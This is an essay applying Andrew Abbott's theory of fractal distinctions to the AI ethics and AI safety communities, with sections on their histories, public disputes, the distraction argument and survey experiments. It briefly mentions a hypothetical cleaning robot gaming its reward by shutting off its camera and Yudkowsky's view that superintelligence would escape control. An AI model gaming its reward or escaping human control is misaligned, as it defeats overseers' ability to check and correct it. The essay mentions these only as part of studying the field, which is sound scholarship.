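# AI ethics and AI safety: whether their divide is a fractal distinction

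## The two research communities and Abbott's theory of fractal distinctions

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study the harms of artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI ethics work on discrimination, opaque decisions, surveillance and other harms that automated systems already cause. They meet mainly at two annual conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Researchers in AI safety work on keeping advanced systems under human control and on preventing misuse and catastrophe, including human extinction. "AI ethics" here refers to the community rather than the branch of philosophy, and many of its members are computer scientists, lawyers or sociologists.

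Outsiders often mistake AI ethics and AI safety for one community. Häggström gives an example in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, told an audience in Austin that November that he had until recently thought the two names were more or less synonymous, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". He compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film, whose names hardly differ.

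The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that academic fields divide along a few oppositions, and that the same oppositions then recur within each camp. If he is right, and if his theory holds outside the social sciences for which he devised it, the division between AI ethics and AI safety should also recur within each community.

### Where the two communities came from

AI safety began when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on machine intelligence, asked what would happen if someone built a system far more capable than any human. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a 2026 conference paper by Roytburg and Miller, summarises their answers. Bostrom argues that because the possible outcomes range from great benefit to catastrophe, research on aligning such a system with human intentions has to come before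 the system is built. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and cause human extinction.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, gave machine learning researchers more to work on than the older worries had. It describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room (negative side effects), or shut off its camera so that it sees no dirt (reward hacking). Its owners can check only a little of its work (scalable oversight). It may try out a wet mop on a power socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (robustness to distributional shift). Roytburg and Miller connect these problems to the older worries: side effects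 to Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips, and oversight to the difficulty of supervising something cleverer than oneself. A typical question in AI safety is still how the makers of a system can be sure that it pursues the objective they meant, even when they cannot check.

AI ethics drew on different fields. Roytburg and Miller list critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the study of how technologies and societies shape each other. Within computer science, a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML) started in 2014 and was a forerunner of the conference now called FAccT. The best-known early result is "Gender Shades" (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. The programs misclassified at most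 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Researchers doing this kind of work ask whom a product already on sale fails and who is accountable for the failure.

The two kinds of question lead to different diagnoses of the same fault. Suppose a hiring program marks down women. A safety researcher of the type Roytburg and Miller describe will trace the fault to a badly specified objective, because the designers told the program to imitate past decisions when they wanted it to find good candidates. An AI ethics researcher will look at the firm's hiring history, whoever decided that past decisions were a fair guide, and the applicants who had no say. Each diagnosis is correct but incomplete, and they lead to different repairs, with different people having the authority to make them.

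Whether the two communities share an ancestry depends on how far back one looks. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes AI safety and fair machine learning, the more technical part of AI ethics, as subfields with separate origins and distinctive research cultures. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) likewise attributes their differences to separate histories. It describes AI safety as working at the highest level of generality and treating machine learning as one tool among others, while fair machine learning stays close to particular social settings. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), by contrast, traces both communities to the ethics of technology, science and technology studies, and safety engineering (the study of accidents in plants and aircraft), and adds Bostrom and Yudkowsky as a further source for AI safety. These accounts are compatible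 because the communities share distant ancestors, but newcomers to each read different texts in the 2010s.

The two communities differ more clearly in their institutions than in their ancestries. FAccT and AIES, two AI ethics conferences, both date from 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used their proceedings up to July 2025, 1,770 papers, as a corpus of AI ethics. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they started from an earlier collection of 383 papers and added 1,397 more from a list of 35 labs and from individual researchers. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, as well as charities such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, university centres and the UK government's AI Security Institute. New work in AI safety often appears first as a preprint or on a blog such as LessWrong.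 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blogs because they lacked usable metadata, so their corpus omits a good part of what safety researchers read.

Funding follows a similar pattern. Roytburg and Miller stress the influence on AI safety of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to wherever they do the most good, and that came to treat preventing human extinction as a very high priority. The movement's largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), has funded much of the safety research outside companies. AI ethics has relied more on universities and older foundations. When Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, its funders included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The AI industry is the one large overlap. It has employed researchers from both communities, and the conflict began there.

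### How the dispute became public

The first rupture was between AI ethics researchers and Google, and had little to do with AI safety. In 2020 Gebru, who co-led a team on ethical AI at Google, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper criticized the race to build ever larger language models. They argued that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from unexamined text, and produce fluent sentences without understanding, and that readers mistake this fluency for meaning. Managers at Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, her co-lead and coauthor. The paper appeared at FAccT in March.

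The AI safety community entered the dispute two years later, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter. It called on all AI labs to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months, for fear of "potentially catastrophic effects on society", and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors rejected the letter's argument, saying that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harms that AI companies were already causing. This was an early and prominent use of the distraction argument. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas say this exchange drew wider attention to the tension between the two communities, which they describe as overlapping.

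Roytburg and Miller see common ground in the episode, counting the broad support for a moratorium among the signs that the communities share a critique of unrestrained development. This describes the letter's signatories fairly but fits the reply less well, since the reply supported government restraint of the companies but rejected the letter's reasons for it. A shared demand is a weak basis for an alliance when the reasons behind it are opposed, and a new provocation followed within two months. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It did not mention discrimination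 or surveillance. Critics in AI ethics saw its industry signatories as warning of a future danger while selling the systems that were already doing damage.

Abbott's theory gives a reason to distrust single dividing lines like the one a newspaper reader could have drawn between AI ethics and AI safety by the summer of 2023.

### What a fractal distinction is

Abbott set out the theory at length in *Chaos of Disciplines* (2000) and turned it into practical advice for researchers in *Methods of Discovery* (2004). His shortest statement of it is *Después de Chaos. Auto similaridad en las ciencias sociales* (2016), the Spanish translation of his essay "After Chaos". He explains there that he wanted to stop social scientists from talking past each other in their endless arguments about "positivism" and "interpretation", where one person would call a piece of work positivist and another would call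 it interpretive.

A fractal is a shape that looks the same at every scale. Abbott's example is the fern, whose fronds are small ferns made up of still smaller ones. A fractal distinction is the simplest structure of this sort. It divides a field into two positions, A and B, and then divides each half in the same way, so that both halves have an A wing and a B wing. Level one separates the two camps, level two separates the wings within each camp, and further levels can follow.

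Sociologists' argument over realism and constructionism shows how a fractal distinction can repeat at several levels. Realists hold that social facts are solid and repeatable, and constructionists hold that people improvise them from past repertoires. At level one, according to Abbott, everyone in sociology knew that those who studied crime were realists, since arrests seemed plainly real, and that sociologists of science were constructionists. At level two, a constructionist critique called labelling theory arose within the study of crime in the 1950s. Its proponents pointed out that a person becomes a "criminal" only after police, prosecutors and courts have each taken a step, and that many offenders drop out along the way, the poor less often than the rich. At level three, the criminologists who had stayed realists disagreed with each other. They all knew that Chicago's crime rate had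 risen by 83 percent in a single year, 1962, only because the police had changed how they reported crime. One group concluded that arrest figures were arbitrary constructions and that researchers should survey victims instead. At level four, the people who designed the victim surveys soon faced the same question again when they asked whether a series of harassing acts was one event or many.

The constructionist half also split. In the 1980s, some sociologists of science argued that science was a given type of knowledge produced by a certain kind of social structure. Others replied that nobody could say what science was without following scientists' daily talk. The rest of the discipline regarded both groups as constructionists.

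A second of Abbott's examples brings out what this does to labels. Positivists believe that one can and should measure social reality formally. Interpretivists believe that meaning arises in interaction and that formal measurement loses it. Surveys are the classic positivist method and ethnography, in which the researcher lives among the people under study, the classic interpretivist one. Each has both wings:

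| | Positivist wing | Interpretivist wing |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | Trust random error to cancel out misunderstandings | Worry about how respondents understand each question |
| Ethnographers | Index and code their field notes and look for patterns in the codes | Consider how particular words worked in particular sentences |

Abbott calls labels such as "positivist" and "interpretivist" indexical, meaning that, like "left" or "here", they have a definite meaning only from a given position. A survey researcher who worries about wording is an interpretivist compared with a colleague who trusts random error, but a positivist compared with any ethnographer, even though her views haven't changed. Abbott remarks that when a stranger says he is a positivist, his listeners learn little until they work out where he stands relative to themselves. Abbott compares this to two people tracing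 how they are related.

The comparison with kinship also explains how people misuse the labels. They can point to a distant common ancestor to present an opponent's position as a variant of their own, or they can ignore the wider family and exaggerate a small difference between siblings. Both moves are tempting in arguments about whether AI ethics is "really" part of AI safety, or the reverse. People can also label the same piece of research "technical" or "critical", depending on what they compare it with.

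Abbott denies that these four positions form a single scale from very positivist to very interpretivist, because the inner two cross over. The ethnographer who codes her notes has, in some respects, more in common with the survey researcher who trusts that errors are random than that researcher has with his own colleague who worries about question wording. The same crossing happened between disciplines. Historians told stories and sociologists looked for general causes, until some historians took up causal methods and, somewhat later, some sociologists took up narrative. The causal historians' methods ended up closer to quantitative social science than to history, and the narrative sociologists' methods closer to history than to sociology, though both groups kept their old identities. On a single scale from narrative to causal, the two groups would have had to pass each other.

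A fractal distinction requires the same opposition to recur within both camps. It also requires a wing of one camp to resemble its counterpart in the other in ways that the rest of its own camp does not. This resemblance across camps is the part of the theory that evidence can count against. Disagreement within a camp is weak evidence of a fractal distinction, since every community has some.

Most real disputes involve several oppositions at once. In the social sciences of the late twentieth century, Abbott writes, a positivist was usually also a realist, preferred analysis to narrative, and believed in knowledge that holds everywhere. He pictures each opposition as a dimension of a space. If everyone who chooses one side of the first opposition also chooses the matching side of all the others, everyone falls on a single line and there is only one distinction. The looser the ties between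 the oppositions, the more of the space researchers fill. New work often comes from breaking a tie, as when the sociologist John Mohr used formal measurement to study culture, a subject normally left to interpretivists. In one study he used a computer to map which kinds of needy people appeared together in nineteenth-century New York charities' descriptions of their clients. Interpretivists complained that people who count words in this way miss meaning altogether, a typical response when one side takes over the other's subject.

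### How fields change, according to Abbott

Abbott distinguishes two ways a field can divide over time. In ordinary differentiation, the parts keep the character of the whole. Biology splits into genetics and ecology, and genetics gives rise to molecular genetics, but all of it remains biology. In a fractal process, A breaks away from B and then splits into an A version and a B version of itself. He names four steps. The orthodoxy splits, it comes into conflict with its offshoot, one side is defeated, and the winners absorb the losers' topics and approaches, reworking them as their own (the Spanish text calls this last step *reconfiguración*). The winning camp now contains a wing that does the losers' work, although everyone in it still thinks they "really" belong to the winners.

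Abbott's best illustration is a debate whose winners ended up taking the losers' side. In the 1970s, American conflict theorists, who saw society as a struggle between groups, defeated the consensus theorists, who saw it as an order held together by shared norms. Their victory brought them into dispute with economists, who saw social order as a mirage produced by individual behaviour in markets. Because the consensus theorists had lost, the conflict theorists now had to explain why institutions last. They began to defend stability themselves, and so became the consensus side in the wider dispute. Adloff and Büttner (2013), in *Die Vielfalt soziologischen Erklärens und die (Un-)Vermeidbarkeit des Eklektizismus*, a German study of Abbott's work, conclude that neither position survives such a victory in its pure form.

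Absorption gives the losers' ideas new names, so younger researchers no longer recognise them in the old books and find them again for themselves. Abbott calls this rediscovery. Adloff and Büttner quote a line from *Chaos of Disciplines*: "A generation triumphs over its elders, then calmly resurrects their ideas". The ideas change when they return because they are combined with different ones. The "symbolic universes" of Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, two sociologists of the 1960s, came back among the followers of Michel Foucault as "discourse", with literary theory in place of phenomenology. Abbott thinks one turn of this cycle takes roughly an academic generation. A first group does unconventional work, a following group writes the textbooks and trains students, and the position then grows broader and vaguer until ambitious newcomers revolt against it. Other groups split repeatedly at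 the extreme edge into ever smaller sects instead of absorbing their opponents, which Abbott calls fractionation. The varieties of academic Marxism are an evident case, Abbott writes, but his main examples in *Chaos of Disciplines* were labelling theory, which eventually became eclectic, and the small groupings within the sociology of science, which did not.

AI research does not obviously meet the conditions of Abbott's theory. Abbott expects fractal cycles mainly where resources are scarce, because money lets a field subdivide in the ordinary way without anyone losing. Research on the harms of AI has been growing fast. Roytburg and Miller count 510 papers from the two communities at major conferences in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. Abbott also relies on university departments, which in the United States hire by discipline and so kept sociologists and historians apart as professions while ideas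 passed freely between them. AI ethics and AI safety have almost no such departments. Their members work in companies, charities, institutes and computer science faculties, and nothing as solid as the job market in sociology holds either group together. Finally, Abbott's claim that the great frameworks never permanently defeat each other covers only the social sciences. Much of the work on both sides of the AI divide is engineering, where some disputes end because one method works better.

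No published study appears to have applied Abbott's theory to AI ethics and AI safety. The closest work is a Montreal AI Ethics Institute essay on "two cultures" within data science. It draws on C. P. Snow's lament about scientists and humanists and on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, and it divides researchers into atomists and holists. The essay makes this division only at level one. Finding out whether the same opposition recurs at level two requires looking inside each community.

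## The case that these are two rival research programmes

Many people in AI ethics and AI safety would say that the two communities pursue different goals, for reasons each finds compelling, and compete for the same money and attention. They would see no need to look for hidden factions within each community.

### The case against AI safety

Critics in AI ethics most often accuse AI safety of being a distraction. As Roytburg and Miller set out the argument, talent, funding and attention are finite, so devoting them to improbable catastrophes leaves less for harms that already happen, disproportionately to marginalised groups. They call the outcome "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative dangers. The editors of *Nature* made this argument in June 2023, a month after the extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay written partly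 in reply, quotes the editors' conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

The worry predates the letters of 2023. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, includes a humanities scholar who found superintelligence very easy to talk about because Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell such good stories about it. The scholar added that this did not make it the greatest risk.

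Other critics distrust warnings that come from the industry. A writer for The Wire Science asked "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One answer was that a company gives up much less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harms it already causes. This may explain why some executives signed the 2023 statement, but not where the idea came from, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were making the argument years before companies were selling chatbots.

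Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and colleagues raised a different objection in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", a 2022 FAccT paper. They argued that people who debate AI policy tend to assume that a product works and then ask whether its use is ethical, when many products do not work. They sorted the failures by where they arise. Some developers attempt the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others make engineering mistakes, build something that fails outside the laboratory, or advertise abilities that the product never had. Shazeda Ahmed, then a postdoctoral fellow at UCLA who studied the AI safety community, explained in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* how critics such as Gebru extend the point. These critics argue that even people who want to halt AI development spread the sellers' hype when they describe the systems as too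 powerful to build.

This objection is stronger against a vendor's demonstration than against AI safety as a whole. Raji and colleagues wrote about products from 2022 and earlier, which are weak evidence about later models. A system that fails at its advertised task can also be dangerous, and much of AI safety starts by assuming that systems will not do what their makers intended.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the goal itself. On DAIR's page for *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their 2024 paper in the online journal *First Monday*, they ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any mental task, became a dominant goal in AI. Their answer is a family of seven ideologies whose initials make up the acronym:

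- transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings
- Extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform the world
- cosmism, the hope of spreading minds through space
- Rationalism, the movement for better reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.

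The argument is partly historical. Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and link the later movements to it through shared members and ideas. They argue that the executives racing to build AGI and the researchers warning about it share a vision in which a well-behaved superintelligence brings utopia. They also argue that engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it has to carry, but nobody can write a similar specification for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can establish that it is safe. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

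Ozy Brennan asks in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether a label for such loosely connected beliefs is informative. A belief's origins also don't determine whether it is true. But the argument about testing does not depend on those origins, so a safety researcher who has never read a transhumanist still has to answer it.

### The case against AI ethics

AI safety researchers have their own reasons for thinking that the other community has its priorities wrong. The best known is how much could be lost. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Many critics find this absurd, because a tiny, unmeasurable change in probability outweighs almost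 any present suffering.

The case for AI safety does not depend on Bostrom's arithmetic, though. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent probability to human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction. Five percent of eight billion people is 400 million, without counting anyone unborn. The main disagreement is over whether such a probability is evidence of anything. Safety researchers see it as a rough estimate from the people best placed to make one, while many in AI ethics see it as a guess about a machine that nobody has built.

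Extinction is also permanent. A regulator can fine the owner of a biased hiring program and make him withdraw it, though often too late for the people it rejected. Nobody would be left to correct an extinction, so safety researchers conclude that they cannot rely on learning from accidents. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives a practical reason for starting early. Adding safety features late costs more and is sometimes infeasible, which leaves developers to release a system without them. The designers of many early internet protocols, for example, did not have security in mind.

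80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Ahmed told Overthink that its advisers had said everybody was working on ethics and nobody on safety from existential risk. She thinks this is no longer true because so much money has since gone into safety. Safety researchers can reply that their funding should be compared with spending on making AI more capable, which is far larger than the budgets of both communities. That comparison may be a reason to prefer safety work to capabilities work, but it is no reason to prefer it to work on fairness.

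Finally, the more technical safety researchers complain that they cannot act on what AI ethics recommends. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Developers can change a model's architecture or training, but a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not specify a change to either. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends datasets and benchmarks because they turn a goal into something concrete that many researchers can work on at once.

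Many AI ethics researchers would answer that the right repair often lies outside the model, as with the hiring program. Safety researchers face the same complaint. According to Ahmed, critical computer scientists find AI safety's terms vague and its successes hard to identify, compared with the systems engineering that keeps aircraft in the air. Roytburg and Miller mention a related charge of "safetywashing" against researchers who substitute benchmark scores for moral criteria.

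### Money, attention and authority

These reasons explain why the communities work on different things, but not why they quarrel. Cardiologists and oncologists also study different problems, yet they rarely attack each other in public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding. Each community also has an interest in holding the authority to decide who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics and which problems deserve a grant.

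The most detailed study of how one side gained these resources is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which also appeared in *First Monday*. In it, Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. They began in 2022 with the Future Fund, a grant-making body backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year. Their qualitative analysis covers four settings in which the community recruits people or produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

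Ahmed and colleagues concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate how recruitment and research reinforce each other with an imagined computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds the community's forums, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads forum papers on making such models safer. The student eventually realises that the community behind all these decisions is also shaping what journalists and policymakers think about AI.

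Ahmed told Overthink that the recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books and built quickly on one another's forum posts. The community was not very big in 2022, but it had rich donors, and it set up its own charities, think tanks and even polling organisations, whose figures on public fear of AI then reached the press. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott help explain how this money gave the movement authority. They compared effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found that claims to scientific and technical expertise were central to how the movement justified its giving.

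A community like this risks hearing mainly from itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, repeats the Ahmed study's warning about "monoculture" in a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalistic article in Transformer, argues more mildly that by building their own institutions, safety researchers escaped the baggage of academia and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

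The Ahmed study is limited evidence for a two-sided divide because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics aside, so they cannot show that it is any less close-knit or any less attached to its own canon. Their starting point probably matters too, since an effective altruist fund, career advice and prize competitions lead to the part of AI safety closest to effective altruism and may miss engineers who came to the subject through their jobs. Even near the centre, the effective altruist label fits loosely. Ahmed recalls people in effective altruist T-shirts and the like telling her that they did not really identify with the movement and just liked the community.

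The study appeared in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's paper. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's two editors, said in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that "AI ethics community" was maybe an appropriate label for the group of social scientists she belonged to. The fullest account of AI safety as a single bloc therefore comes from a venue on the other side of the dispute, though that does not make its findings wrong. AI safety has produced no equally full account of AI ethics.

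### Testing the distraction argument on the public

The distraction argument is a causal claim that researchers can test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides it into the claims that talk of existential risk makes politicians concentrate on future developments and that this comes at the expense of current harms. The paper finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to current harms did not fall as talk of extinction grew, and in some cases it rose. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attention to nearly everything about AI rose after the release of ChatGPT, and attention to current harms might have risen further if nobody had mentioned extinction.

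An experiment avoids that difficulty by comparing people who have just read such warnings with similar people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June, balancing each sample for ideology and gender. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

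Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on AI's capability to cause each outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and its impact if it happened. The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. If the distraction argument holds for individual readers, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate risks. The table shows their effect on those ratings, with p-values in brackets, adjusted for the number of tests.

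| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven figures points towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. The larger June study did not reproduce the drop. The only clearly significant result is in the opposite direction, as if a frightening story about AI makes people somewhat more worried about AI in general. Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate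 harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post adds that any bias Hoes had ran the other way, since she had announced the findings with a remark about "sci-fi doom". Hoes made a weaker claim to the University of Zurich, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

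Her version is better. The control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measure only the effect of five more headlines. Participants could also give every risk a high score, whereas someone dividing up a budget has to give less to one risk to give more to another.

Later work has added little on the causal question. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for a foundation, a campaign agency and similar organisations, tested messages about AI on the public. They report that concern rises when people hear about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They were looking for effective messages and did not measure distraction. If they are right, however, warnings of extinction hold too little of the public's attention to displace much else.

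### Budgets and laws

The distraction argument is more plausible for institutions, because grant officers and legislators have to choose between priorities, but it has been tested much less there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether it occurs in funding, agenda-setting and regulation.

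Whether AI safety takes money from AI ethics depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. An effective altruist donor who lost interest in AI would probably fund pandemic work or deworming tablets before fairness research, so that donor's gifts to AI safety may take money from poor countries rather than from AI ethics. But public grants for safety and fairness can come from the same budget. Ahmed mentions pools of about 20 million dollars that safety philanthropists helped to create at the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. Through such arrangements, one community's donors can influence what a public agency funds.

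Ahmed also applies the argument to policymakers' time. She told Overthink that the American executive order on AI took a lot of energy away from more ordinary regulation, because its drafters were preparing for people who might buy enough computing power to create something like a weapon. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also had sections on discrimination and workers, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both hiring software and the most capable general models. One law can therefore deal with both kinds of harm, although the final text does not show what its drafters gave up to finish it.

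A British decision supports the critics better. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus set aside bias, a subject central to AI ethics, and kept several subjects that belong to AI safety. However, the government's stated reasons were national security and crime, so warnings about extinction may have had little to do with the decision.

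### What the account predicts

If AI ethics and AI safety are rival programmes, a researcher's community should be enough to predict most of her views. AI ethics researchers should largely agree about which harms matter most, what to study and what research is for, and AI safety researchers should agree on different answers. Mixed positions and papers with authors from both communities should be rare.

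Rival research programmes should also argue with each other, but AI ethics and AI safety rarely do so in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers on how far each engages with the other community and combines the concerns of both. The model classed 95.4 percent as "disengagement" and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", meaning that they try to discredit the other side. AI ethics papers were more likely than AI safety papers to be in this second category. The two sides have argued mostly in open letters, editorials and interviews.

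Silence like this is to be expected if the gap between the two communities is wide, but it is not evidence that either community is united. Ahmed, whose study treats AI safety as one coherent community, told Overthink that its members are very divided over regulation and that setting AI ethics against AI safety had never made sense to her. Both Abbott's theory and the rivalry account allow for a wide gap. They differ over whether the people on each side agree with one another.

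## The case that there is no single line between them

The plural and fractal views describe disagreements within a community differently. On the plural view, these disagreements run in many directions, so two safety researchers who agree about the risk of extinction may disagree about whether companies should release their models openly. On the fractal view, which follows from Abbott's theory, they repeat the disagreement between the communities on a smaller scale. Both views deny that the two camps are united, but different evidence would count against each.

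### Many disagreements, two camps

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotypes, which it calls Ethics and Alignment. The stereotypical member of Ethics worries about social harms, thinks their causes are social, regards recent claims about AI as hype, holds developers responsible for what they build, and rejects effective altruism. The stereotypical member of Alignment worries about extinction, treats it as a technical problem, believes the recent claims about AI, thinks competition leaves developers limited control over the future, and is an effective altruist.

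Each stereotype attributes five opinions to one person, though few of them depend on one another. Someone can expect AI to become very powerful and still think the main danger is that a handful of companies will own it. Bristow and colleagues list nine questions on which people disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be quantified, and whether openly released models will pose a significant risk. If each question had only two answers, there would be 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of opinions, but the binary picture allows only two.

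Some well-known people fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues cite the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" shares Alignment's belief in the power of AI and Ethics's scorn for talk of extinction, but has little patience with either side's calls for restraint. Both the political left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. The socialist magazine *Jacobin*, for example, published a case for longtermism in 2022. Other groups belong to neither community, such as security professionals, open-source developers and the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, the one-page version of Bristow and colleagues' paper that appeared at AIES, makes the same point about the quarrel between accelerationists and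 more cautious people.

Bristow and colleagues use an idea from political science called ideological sorting to explain why the conflict looks two-sided when opinions are this varied. Sorting happens when people's separate opinions line up until people fall into two exclusive groups. It differs from disagreement because it can increase while the number of people holding each opinion stays the same. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 50 consider extinction a serious risk and 50 favour open models. If the two opinions are unrelated, 25 researchers hold each of the four combinations of views, and a researcher's opponent on extinction has an even chance of being an ally on open models. If the opinions are fully sorted, the researchers form two groups of 50, and an opponent on one question is an opponent on both.

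Sorting does change how people treat one another. In the unsorted group, the majority on one question includes many people from the minority on the other, and people who disagree now may need each other's support later. Sorting makes it easier to stereotype the other side and harder to hold a mixed position in public. Bristow and colleagues cite research that treats heavy sorting as a risk factor for destructive conflict, and give climate policy and the Covid-19 pandemic as cases where division weakened the response to a common problem.

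An unsorted community also has more "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side is right about something or that their own side is wrong. They are persuasive because nobody can attribute their opinion to loyalty. The safety researcher Andrew Critch did this when he criticised colleagues who dismiss harms short of extinction. So did a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who asked people to stop talking about "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. When everyone who half agrees with the other side keeps quiet, each may think they are the only one.

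Bristow and colleagues also mention someone from Ethics who acknowledged that not all recent enthusiasm about AI is snake oil. They withhold that reference, several others, and the names of everyone who commented on their draft because the topic was so sensitive. Their caution suggests that the camps mattered socially in 2024, even if the stereotypes described few people accurately.

It is not known how many researchers fit the stereotypes. Bristow and colleagues argue from examples and say they know of no comprehensive map of opinion. Their examples show that some people hold mixed positions, but such people would also exist in a field where nine out of ten researchers fitted a stereotype.

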